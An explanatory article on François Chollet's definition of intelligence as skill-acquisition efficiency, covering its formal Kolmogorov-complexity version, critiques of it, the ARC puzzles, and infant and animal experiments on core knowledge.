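# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency versus a repertoire of learned skills

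## Skill and the ability to acquire it

Skill-acquisition efficiency is a definition of intelligence from artificial intelligence (AI) research. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also gave it a mathematical form and introduced a set of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to test machines by it. Under this definition, a system's intelligence is how much new skill it gains relative to the priors and experience it uses. What it can already do does not count by itself. Skill is how well the system performs a particular task at a given moment. Priors are anything the system has before it starts a task that helps with that task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives about the task while learning it.

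Researchers disagree about why some learners are quicker than others. Some suspect a small, general mechanism that has little to do with knowledge. Others think it is because quick learners already know a great deal. Versions of this disagreement predate the puzzles, and some predate computers.

### Two definitions of AI

In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI as the science of getting machines to do "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". A program that plays draughts meets this definition, whatever method it uses. José Hernández-Orallo, who surveyed methods of testing AI in 2017, attributed a different definition to John McCarthy, another founder. In Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase, AI is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet notes that McCarthy thought such generality would come from better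 knowledge bases, meaning larger stores of facts for the machine to draw on.

The two definitions require different tests. Under Minsky's definition, a tester can announce the task in advance and look only at the result. Under McCarthy's, the tester has to keep the task secret from the machine and its builders, who would otherwise prepare the machine for it. Minsky's approach prevailed for a long time, and until the mid-1980s many AI textbooks did not mention learning.

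Current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, differ in the same way. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) separate definitions based on the tasks AI can do out of the box from those based on the tasks it can learn to do. They prefer the second kind, partly because a tester can measure how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas a definition based on existing abilities needs an ever longer list of benchmarks.

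Psychologists make a similar distinction within human intelligence. Raymond Cattell's theory, in its 1971 form, distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through a problem without a ready method, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and practised abilities a person has built up. Working out the next shape in an unfamiliar series draws mostly on fluid intelligence, and giving the meaning of a rare word draws on crystallized intelligence. Chollet matches skill to crystallized intelligence and the ability to acquire skill to fluid intelligence. The match is rough, since he counts reading, for example, as a crystallized ability, but reading is also one of the main tools people use to learn other things.

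### The chess argument

Nobody is born knowing chess, or with a talent for chess alone. A person who plays at a high level must have learned the game over years, using abilities that would have been useful for many other things. An observer can therefore safely infer a general ability to learn from a person's skill at chess.

The inference fails for machines, which the field took some decades to discover. In 1973 the psychologist and computing pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. Many researchers expected that a machine would need all of these to beat the best players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves and replies and choosing the move that left it best off against the strongest defence. Neither the program nor what its makers had learned carried over to anything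 except similar board games. Chollet argues that someone with general abilities can use them to learn chess, but that there is no clear path from chess to those abilities.

Denying that a chess program is intelligent can seem like changing the standard after a machine has met it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the chess project involved plenty of intelligence, all of it the engineers'. They worked out a method and wrote it down as a program, which in his view is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof.

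In Chollet's phrase, the engineers "bought" the skill, in this case by building the solution in as priors. Developers can also produce skill with training data, which matters more for modern systems because they do learn. Imagine a program that is only a huge table of game situations, each listed with a good move. In a new situation, it plays the move listed for the closest match. Given unlimited recorded play, such a program could master any video game, though it would never learn what to do except near situations already in the table. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were fairly similar. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but it could only play a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

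The lookup table proves that data can raise skill without improving the ability to generalize. Chollet goes further and treats that ability as independent of both priors and data. A lookup table cannot establish this for all learners, because its way of generalizing is fixed from the start. Other learners might get better at learning as they gain knowledge, and the two camps disagree about whether they do.

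Some critics also doubt whether the definition captures intelligence at all. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a concept reduces to it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. These are fair objections to the use of the word "intelligence", but they do little to weaken the chess argument, which needs only the premise that having a skill differs from being able to acquire skills.

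Researchers also disagree about how general human learning is. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, as an example of how poorly humans adapt to chess, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. They argue that people adapt superbly to the range of tasks they evolved for but badly to tasks outside it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. Chollet is closer to them than to Hassabis. He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", and points out that people who are good at finding a short route through a set of points do remarkably badly when asked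 to find the longest one.

### Five terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and predicts the next fragment, and it can produce an answer, an essay or a computer program by doing this repeatedly.

Pretraining, the long first stage of making such a model, automatically adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Whatever the model learns in this stage is part of its priors when it is later given a new task.

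In-context learning happens after training and does not change the model's weights. A user puts a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. The model does not retain what it learned from the examples once the input is gone.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working at length before it answers. It can try an approach, find a mistake and start again along the way, but this uses far more computation per question.

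Program search instead generates many candidate programs, runs each on the given examples and keeps those that produce the right outputs. It then applies one of them to the new case.

The chess argument applies to language models because of pretraining. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet described these models as a "big interpolative memory" that answers by blending stored patterns, and said that developers improve them by cramming in as much knowledge as possible. If he was right, most of a model's skill comes from the volume of its training data. But if a model has trained on enough text to pick up an unfamiliar task from three examples, pretraining seems to have given it some learning ability as well as skill.

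### Where quick learning might come from

On the *compact-capacity view*, quick learning comes from a small, general mechanism that is largely separable from knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists at all, instead of a collection of unrelated special-purpose solutions. His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares this structure to arithmetic. A few simple laws underlie countless facts about adding and dividing bags of apples, and he argues that systems trained in many different ways similarly learn the same lessons about how to think accurately.

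Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a neuroscience-based version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He takes the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as an existence proof. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same layered structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with that one design, unmodified, people developed farming, science and rockets. The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also traces the hypothesis of a single learning algorithm to him.

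A short genome limits how complicated a newborn's brain design can be, but not what an adult brings to a new task after decades of learning, so the existence proof is weaker than it looks. The cortex is also not entirely uniform. *Is general intelligence simple*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites people who can no longer tell faces apart after damage to one region but can still tell other objects apart.

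On the *accumulated-skill view*, a learner picks up new tasks quickly because it can reuse a large stock of earlier skills and knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson defended this view in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He expects the breadth of future machines to come mainly from vast mental content and computing power, and only in small part from new insights into the architecture of thinking. He argues that most of the value in the history of innovation came from many small improvements. He also cites Doug Lenat, who concluded from his early self-improving program, Eurisko, that the more one knows, the faster one can learn.

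Yudkowsky had pointed to the gulf between humans and chimpanzees, and to the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Hanson answers that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate insights through culture, which helps only above a certain threshold. He adds that test scores could be correlated for mundane reasons such as brain chemistry. Hanson also admits that Lenat's later system, CYC, poses a problem for his view, since it held a great deal of knowledge but did not learn fast. He suggests that it may have needed more content or different content.

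The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby partly supported the view of intelligence as a repertoire. Answering the website Edge's annual question in 2015, he denied that there is any master algorithm for general intelligence and held that intelligence grows by adding qualitatively different programs together. But many of the programs he had in mind are inherited, so on his account the brain has a rich stock of them before it learns anything.

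The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue against the idea of a fully general intelligence. The theorem does not refute the compact-capacity view, because a simple mechanism could still do well on real-world problems, which are a tiny and orderly fraction of the possible ones. Few of the view's defenders need to claim more than that.

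Some positions fall in between. A contributor to the discussion *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* holds that a general algorithm exists but is useful only when it operates on a complicated model of the world and a collection of rules of thumb. Chollet's more recent position sounds similar. According to Summify's summary of a 2026 interview, he guessed that AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base.

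### What each view predicts

Suppose an experimenter keeps the rule of a puzzle the same but replaces the usual symbols with strange ones, or the nouns with nonsense words. A compact learning mechanism should keep learning at roughly the same pace, because the structure of the problem has not changed. A learner that depends on its stock of learned skills should slow down or fail, because it no longer recognizes which of them apply. However, a system may also do worse because it finds the new symbols hard to read, and a drop for that reason is not evidence about learning.

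The views differ more sharply over system size. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. If intelligence is accumulated skill, a small system that knows little should learn slowly in nearly every domain. A small system that does very well on one family of puzzles would not settle the question, since its designers may have built in the skill through priors, as Deep Blue's designers did.

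*Is general intelligence simple* argues that if the mechanism is compact, a system that gets better at predicting in one field should also get better in many others, including fields new to it. If general intelligence is instead an ensemble of narrow abilities, the system has to learn most new fields separately, and it should gain most where a new field overlaps with old ones. A commenter objects that getting good at chess partly means learning particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help even at Go, whatever kind of system learned them. How fast a system learns a new field is therefore a better measure than how well it scores there at first.

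The remaining disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes all expect general ability to arrive suddenly, once some system has the core of it. On the accumulated-skill view, it should grow steadily as training broadens. A sudden jump would not by itself settle the question, because the in-between position also allows for one when a system's model of the world becomes rich enough for the general algorithm to be useful.

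If intelligence comes mostly from a compact mechanism, an AI system that acquires that mechanism could become capable in many domains at nearly the same time, including ones for which nobody had trained or tested it. If intelligence comes mostly from accumulated skill, capability should spread more gradually, domain by domain, as training broadens.

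## The formal definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Expressing skill-acquisition efficiency as a number requires measuring knowledge, experience and difficulty in the same unit, and Chollet (2019) uses bits. A learner's prior knowledge counts for as many bits as it saves in writing down a solution to the task, and experience counts for the further bits it saves. The formula compares these savings with how much of the solution was still missing.

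### Learners and skill programs

Formally, a task is anything that presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. The learner, which Chollet calls the *intelligent system*, writes a *skill program* that produces the responses. For example, IBM's engineers were the intelligent system behind Deep Blue and Deep Blue was their skill program, while a human chess player combines the two.

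Learning happens in a *training phase*. The task presents a situation and the current skill program responds. The learner then uses the situation, the response and the feedback to update itself and write a new program. This repeats until training ends, and Chollet calls the whole sequence a *curriculum*.

In the *evaluation phase*, the last skill program handles new situations without the learner's help. It may keep a memory of its own, but the learner can no longer rewrite it. Its score in this phase is its skill. Any flexibility it needs for the new situations must therefore be built in before training ends.

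### Measuring information by program length

The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols s, written H(s) and also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it contains no pattern and the program has to include the whole record.

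*Relative* complexity, written H(s|t), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. If s is the corrected edition of a long novel and t is the first printing, H(s) is large but H(s|t) is small, because the program needs only the list of corrections. The difference between H(s) and H(s|t) is the amount of information that t contains about s.

A skill program is also a string of symbols, so it has a complexity. Chollet sets the scale with the shortest program, here called S, that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation phase. If S is 1,000 bits long, a hint that leaves 900 bits to specify provides 100 bits, or 0.1 of the solution. The learner does not have to find S, and its own program may be much longer.

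### Generalization difficulty

Let R be the shortest program that gets the best possible score in training. The generalization difficulty of a task is the share of S that is still missing once R is available:

difficulty = H(S|R) / H(S)

The difficulty is 0 if R already does well enough in evaluation, and close to 1 if R is no help.

R, the shortest program that fits the training data, can fail on new data. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, suggests that this program should also be the most likely to work on new data, but Chollet gives a counterexample with three labelled points on a line. A learner first sees two of them, −0.75 with the label False and 0.15 with the label True. One of the shortest programs that labels both correctly outputs True whenever the number is greater than 0. The third point, −0.1, is labelled True, so this program gets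 it wrong. A nearest-neighbour program, which stores the training points and copies the label of the closest one, gets it right because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. But the nearest-neighbour program is longer, since it has to contain the data.

Chollet argues that the shortest program for the past leaves out everything the past did not require, some of which may be useful later. Preparing for an uncertain future takes extra bits. But the example proves only that the shortest program can fail. If the third label had been False, the short rule would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong, and the first two points could not determine what that label would be.

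Stranger still, some scientific discoveries earn no credit under the formula. Suppose a scientist works out a simple law from a table of measurements, and the law is the shortest program that fits the table. If it then predicts new measurements, the generalization difficulty was zero, however long the discovery took. Chollet accepts the general point, holding that intelligence is more than curve-fitting and that a system that always produces the simplest program for its data can do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty. Still, most people would call discovering such a law a good example of intelligence. The discovery earns no credit because the formula leaves out computation, and finding a very short program takes a great deal of it.

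### Priors, experience and the full formula

Let L be the state of the learner before training. Its priors are the share of the solution that this initial state already supplies:

priors = (H(S) − H(S|L)) / H(S)

For experience, the calculation goes step by step. At each step the learner is in some state, which has changed since the start, and it receives some data. The experience at that step is the number of bits by which the data shorten what remains to be specified:

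experience at one step = (H(S | current state) − H(S | current state and new data)) / H(S)

The experience total for a curriculum is the sum of the experience at each step. Data count only if they are relevant to the solution and new to the learner. A second copy of an example adds nothing if the learner fully absorbed the first, but it counts if the learner did not, so a forgetful learner's total keeps growing as examples are repeated.

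Chollet also adjusts the difficulty to the learner. A task may require a big departure from the training data and still be easy for a system whose developers built in the missing piece. The adjusted difficulty is H(S|R, L) / H(S), the share of the solution that neither R nor the learner's initial state supplies. The core of the definition is then:

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

This covers one task and one curriculum. A learner might succeed with one set of examples and fail with another, so Chollet adds up the results for all the curricula that bring it to the required skill, each weighted by its probability. He multiplies the total for each task by a number that represents how valuable the skill is, and averages over all the tasks under consideration, which he calls the scope:

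intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × sum over successful curricula of (probability × difficulty / (priors + experience))]

In a second version, the required skill is the highest level the learner can reach on each task, instead of a level the tester sets in advance.

### Two learners with the same skill

In a hypothetical example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners both reach the required skill. The task's value and the skill level are the same for both, so only the ratio matters.

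| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 200 bits (0.2) | 800 bits (0.8) |
| Experience | 300 bits (0.3) | 100 bits (0.1) |
| Difficulty | 500 bits (0.5) | 100 bits (0.1) |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 1 | about 0.11 |

B scores a ninth as much as A, even though it needed only a third as much experience and would seem the quicker learner to someone who watched only the training. Its score is lower because it began with most of the solution and had little left to work out, while A had to work out half the solution without help from its initial state or its training.

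In the formula, one bit of priors counts as much as one bit of experience, and there is no separate reward for needing few examples. If B had started with 100 bits and gained the other 800 in training, its ratio would be the same, as long as the difficulty did not change.

### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can compute H for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, and because it prints the string, the string's complexity could not be above a million bits. Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H.

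Upper limits on a string's complexity are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints the string is one. They do not help much here, because the formula needs differences between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers do not determine the difference between them.

H also depends on the choice of programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes H by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which hardly matters for very long strings. But Gurevich points out that the constant can greatly change a ratio. Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

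A much smaller change, adding 1,000 bits to every program length, would alter the comparison between A and B. The extra bits cancel out in the numerators for priors and experience, which are differences, but not in the numerator for difficulty. For A, the difficulty becomes 1,500/2,000 and the priors and experience together become 500/2,000, so its ratio rises from 1 to 3. B's rises from 0.11 to 1.22. A's ratio is still higher, but it is about two and a half times B's instead of nine times, and with other figures the order could change too.

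Gurevich grants that one could in principle fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible. That would make the comparisons consistent, though still impossible to compute. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and concludes that it can motivate and inspire the approach but is not really its foundation. This seems right, because the formula shows what a fair comparison has to control for, and a tester can try to control for those things without measuring them in bits.

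The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, works in this way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a set of games without instructions. The designers wanted each game to be new, so they checked whether a single program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough measure of relative complexity that uses working programs instead of the shortest possible ones. To measure efficiency, the foundation counts a player's moves and uses this one number to stand for data, time, computing power and risk, a decision it calls "opinionated".

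### Choosing the tasks and the pass mark

Even if H could be computed exactly, the result would depend on which tasks are in the scope and how they are weighted. Suppose one system has a ratio of 1 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on learning languages, and another has the reverse. They tie if the two tasks have equal weight, but if one task counts double, the system with the higher ratio on that task counts as more intelligent.

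Chollet thinks this is unavoidable, since no system is intelligent in relation to every possible task. He recommends measuring AI against the range of things that people can learn. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition human-centred. That is true, and a definition meant to cover any possible mind would need a different scope. For comparing machines with people, a human scope is one reasonable choice.

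The required level of skill can also affect which learner counts as more intelligent. Chen describes two students, one of whom learns fast until about 90% mastery and then slows down, while the other starts slowly but overtakes near the end. Chen takes the definition to assume that everyone learns at a constant rate, but the formula does not need that assumption, because it only adds up what a learner used to reach a given level. Even so, the first student may rank higher if the pass mark is 90%, and the second if it is 99%. Chollet's second version avoids an arbitrary pass mark by letting each learner go as far as it can, but it then compares learners at different levels.

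Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats such choices as a governance problem and grades five kinds of definition of artificial general intelligence by how well they could settle a public dispute about whether a system qualifies. Chollet's definition gets high marks for being testable, requiring breadth and specifying a standard of comparison. It gets middling marks for clarity about whether the system must set its own goals. Its marks for stability over time are also middling, because scores on the first and second ARC tests are not comparable. A definition based on human psychometric tests gets the same marks, and no other does better overall.

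The high mark for testability applies to the puzzles, since nobody can compute the formula. The criticism that Aguilera Briones considers sharpest also concerns the puzzles. It is that the approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That reply is weaker now because the paper's evidence is out of date. The paper relies on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24% on the second test, and AI systems have since come close to full marks on both sets of grid puzzles. The puzzles can no longer reveal a gap in systems that solve them, and the question is now what solving them proves. These objections don't apply to the formula, which could apply to learning Portuguese or plumbing as well as to coloured grids.

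### Is this intelligence?

Chen judges definitions by criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. One criterion is that the new concept should stay reasonably close to the old one, and Chen thinks learning efficiency fails it. Many studies find that children are better at learning than adults, so on this definition intelligence would decline with age.

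The formula does allow for this. An adult learning a new card game is like learner B, with plenty of relevant knowledge and little left to work out, and a child may be more like A. But Chollet's measure is meant to correspond to fluid intelligence, and psychologists already hold that fluid abilities decline over adult life while vocabulary and general knowledge last much longer. The result is therefore strange only if "intelligence" has to cover both fluid abilities and accumulated knowledge.

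Chen's other examples are weaker. One is that AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, and so would score far higher than people. But memorizing is enough only when the evaluation repeats the training, and in that case the difficulty and the score are both zero. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula has data in the denominator, so a system that uses more of the relevant information to reach the same skill gets a lower score.

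*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which also uses Kolmogorov complexity, responds to the same complaint that it merely redefines the word. It argues that the complaint assumes a "real" intelligence that the definition fails to capture, even though no definition is generally accepted. This only partly answers the complaint, because people can agree that a definition misses something important without agreeing on a better one, as the case of the scientist and the simple law suggests.

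Chollet defends the definition more modestly, as a useful change of perspective for research and a basis for new tests, and says that it is not the one true definition of intelligence. On those terms, it should be judged by whether the tests it inspires reveal something that ordinary tests of skill do not. This defence works well against complaints about the word "intelligence", and fairly well against Gurevich's complaints about the mathematics. It helps less with the problem of accounting for what a learner already knows, because a test cannot control for priors if nobody can say what they are.

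### What happens to a well-prepared system

A system that contains the complete solution before training begins has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores zero on that task. The lookup table from the chess argument is such a system, and most people would agree with its score. But the same arithmetic applies by degrees to any learner, so the more it already knows that is relevant to a task, the less credit it can get for learning the rest.

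Its test results may improve at the same time. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the earlier grid puzzles. The developer has the model invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what the test might contain. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Under Chollet's formula, a model trained this way would have larger priors and face less difficulty, so its measured intelligence on those puzzles could fall while its score rose.

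This matters for the disagreement about where quick learning comes from. On the accumulated-skill view, a doctor learns about a new disease quickly because she knows a lot about similar ones. Chollet's formula divides by that prior knowledge, so the more of it she has, the lower her score for the same performance. If the accumulated-skill view is correct, much of what looks like quick learning should disappear from the ratio once priors are measured properly, whereas on the compact-capacity view a good deal should remain. The definition doesn't settle which will happen, but it implies that a raw test score can't decide the question, even on a test full of new problems, unless the tester also knows what prior knowledge and experience each system had.

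The formula would mostly fail to subtract the advantage of a better method of searching for solutions. Such a method saves computation but may add very little information about any particular solution, so it would hardly increase the priors. A learner could acquire the method through long practice, and the formula would then treat it much like a talent the learner had from the start.

### Pretraining as priors or as experience

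Suppose a language model solves an unfamiliar puzzle after seeing three examples. Its initial state could be the finished model, just before it sees the puzzle. Pretraining is then part of its priors, and the three examples are its only experience. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how models handle the ARC puzzles, interprets Chollet this way and treats the rule that the model infers from the examples as the skill. But the initial state could also be the untrained network, with random weights, in which case the trillions of words in its training data count as experience.

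The second reading is appealing when models are compared with people. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) objects to GPT models as scientific models of how humans process sentences because they train on more sentences than anyone will encounter in a lifetime. The paper also considers the counterargument that pretraining stands in for what evolution has given people, and replies that evolution gave people an ability for language in general, not knowledge of a particular language such as English. This is a good reason to doubt that pretraining corresponds to human evolution, but it doesn't show that all of pretraining corresponds to childhood.

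*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) attributes the gap between how much data children and models need to a difference in prior knowledge. A child inherits the ability to acquire a language, while a model has to extract the equivalent from its training text. If so, some of that text substitutes for evolution and some for a child's own experience. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, describe evolution as an outer loop that shapes the inner loop of learning within a lifetime, whereas a standard artificial network goes through a single large training procedure. Birth is a natural place to separate an animal's priors from its experience, but a language model's training has no equivalent point.

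Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience matters, even though a bit of each has the same weight, because only the total for priors has an upper limit. Priors can never exceed the information in the whole solution, since they depend only on what the learner has at the start. But if a network needs a thousand exposures to a fact before it retains it, the formula may count much the same information as experience again and again. This wasteful pretraining could make the total for experience enormous, whereas counting it as priors would add no more than the information in the fact itself, since only the finished model matters.

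The two readings therefore measure different things. If pretraining counts as priors, the formula measures how efficiently the finished model learns new puzzles. If pretraining counts as experience, it measures how efficiently the training method and network design turned random weights into that model. The results can differ greatly because a very slow learner may become a quick one, so someone who calls a language model a fast learner and someone who calls it hopelessly inefficient could both be right.

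Whichever reading we choose, we still have to find out what the model knows. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) distinguishes ordinary pretraining, which gives a network information it can use later, from "prior-training", which gives it a disposition to learn certain kinds of things easily. A system such as ChatGPT might do well on the paper's language-learning tests, but it was trained on so much language that the experimenter could not tell whether it succeeded because it was disposed to learn well or because its training data had included similar material.

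The same problem applies to puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that how well current AI systems reason about a subject depends on how well their training covered it, and they regard human reasoning as much less bound to knowledge. They say the field still needs new ideas, including methods for separating knowledge from reasoning. Without such a method, nobody can even roughly estimate a large language model's priors for a given puzzle, so the denominator of Chollet's formula is unknown for the systems that people most want to measure.

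## Experiments on what infants and newborn animals know from the start

Chollet tried to avoid the problem of unknown priors by basing his test on knowledge that everyone has. He meant his puzzles to require only core knowledge, a set of basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists believe are innate. He took the list from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and acknowledged that researchers had not yet established exactly what belongs on it.

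### Spelke's list and how it changed

Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that the mind has a small number of systems, each built on a few principles, and they think the evidence is good for four. They reject two popular alternatives, that people start life with a single learning system that can pick up any regularity in their experience, and that evolution gave them hundreds or thousands of special-purpose devices.

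The principles for objects are that things hold together as they move, travel along connected paths and affect each other only by contact. A separate system covers agents, which pursue goals efficiently. The number system represents approximate quantities and lets people compare, add and subtract them. The geometry system represents the distances and directions of the surfaces around us. Spelke and Kinzler also suggested there may be a fifth system, for telling members of one's own group from outsiders. In one of their studies, six-month-olds looked longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language than at one who had spoken a foreign language.

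Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) describes six systems. She now calls the geometry system "places", because people and animals use it to find their way around. She has also added a system for "forms", which covers the shapes and uses of particular kinds of things, such as trees. Her account of the social system has changed the most. According to *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), it now concerns people who share attention and emotion and form lasting relationships. She holds that all six systems work automatically and unconsciously throughout life, and that other animals have many of them.

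Chollet's list matches the four systems of 2007, so the theory behind his test has since grown by half.

### How looking-time experiments work

Babies can't answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, a baby sees the same event again and again until it starts looking for less time. The experimenter then shows two new events in turn, one of which breaks a rule that the baby might know. Babies tend to look longer at new or surprising things. If they look longer at the event that breaks the rule, and the two events are equally new in other ways, the experimenter infers that they expected the rule to hold.

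Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method in 1983 to study how four-month-olds perceive objects. The babies saw a rod with a block in front of its middle. Once they had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away to reveal either one long rod or two short ones. Babies who had seen a stationary rod looked equally long at both. But if the two visible ends had moved back and forth together, babies looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had seen the ends as parts of one object. The difference surprised the experimenters, because adults see a connected rod in both cases.

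In an experiment on how infants understand agents, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when the hand touched it. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The babies looked longer when the hand still took the roundabout path than when it reached straight for the object, as if they had expected the direct path. They did not look longer at the roundabout path if the object had lit up without being touched.

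Newborns are somewhat sensitive to number. In a study by Véronique Izard and colleagues, they heard sequences of syllables while looking at arrays of shapes, and looked longer when the number of shapes matched the number of syllables. They distinguished 4 from 12 this way, but not 4 from 8. By six months, babies can tell apart numbers that differ by a factor of two.

Babies cannot walk, so the best-known study of how humans locate places measured where 18-month-old toddlers searched for a hidden toy. The toddlers saw an experimenter hide the toy in a corner of a rectangular room, and were then turned round with their eyes closed until they were disoriented. They searched in corners that fitted the shape of the room but, like rats, ignored a brightly coloured wall that they could have used to work out which of those corners was right.

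In an experiment on the system for social beings, four-month-olds watched one character copy a second character's action while a third responded differently. The infants later looked longer at the character that had copied. The system for forms has the least evidence, and Spelke describes it as the least studied of the six.

### What longer looking shows

A longer look shows that a baby can tell two events apart, but why the baby looks longer is harder to establish. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, then placed a box in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen went all the way over, apparently through the box, than when it stopped where the box should have been. The experimenters concluded that the babies knew the hidden box was still there. But the full swing also involves more movement,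 and Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*, attributed the result to a simple preference for watching things move.

Objections like this are strongest against a single experiment. A preference for movement can't explain the rod study, because both test displays moved the same way. Spelke also reports that studies of what babies reach for agree with studies of where they look. But each new result needs its own controls, and many of the early studies tested only a few dozen babies.

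Some of the early findings have held up. In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds looked longer when one doll joined another behind a screen and the screen then dropped to reveal only one. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined 26 samples from Wynn's study and its successors, with 550 babies in all, and found a reliable but modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

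A well-known finding that babies prefer helpers did not replicate in a large study. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a character trying to climb a hill, a helper who pushed it up and a hinderer who pushed it down. Nearly all the six- and ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this finding in 37 laboratories by ManyBabies, an international network that repeats infant studies on a large scale. The analysis included 567 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About half saw the social version, and 49% of those chose the helper, about what random choice would produce.

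The preference for the helper may develop later or be too weak to detect with this method. Spelke had already doubted the usual interpretation because babies might reach for the helper out of curiosity, since it ended a series of failed attempts and let something new happen. The failure to detect the preference weakens the case for innate social judgement, but it has little bearing on the theory's claims about objects, number and geometry, which matter most for grid puzzles.

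### Animals raised without the relevant experience

Even a perfect looking-time study of four-month-olds cannot rule out learning, because the infants have already had four months to look at the world. Experimenters cannot deprive a human baby of sight to find out what it would know without experience, but they can control everything an animal sees from birth.

Richard Walk and Eleanor Gibson tested whether animals have to learn to avoid a drop. They used a "visual cliff", a platform with a sheet of glass on either side. The floor was just below one sheet and far below the other. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved over a few days. The cats can't have learned this from falling, because the glass had always held them.

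Newly hatched chicks are especially useful because they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, so an experimenter can find out what they recognize by watching where they go. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a cardboard triangle partly hidden behind a bar. A few days later, the chicks chose a complete triangle over one with the hidden part missing, although they had never seen a complete one. The experiment is equivalent to the rod study, except that the chicks had not had months of visual experience.

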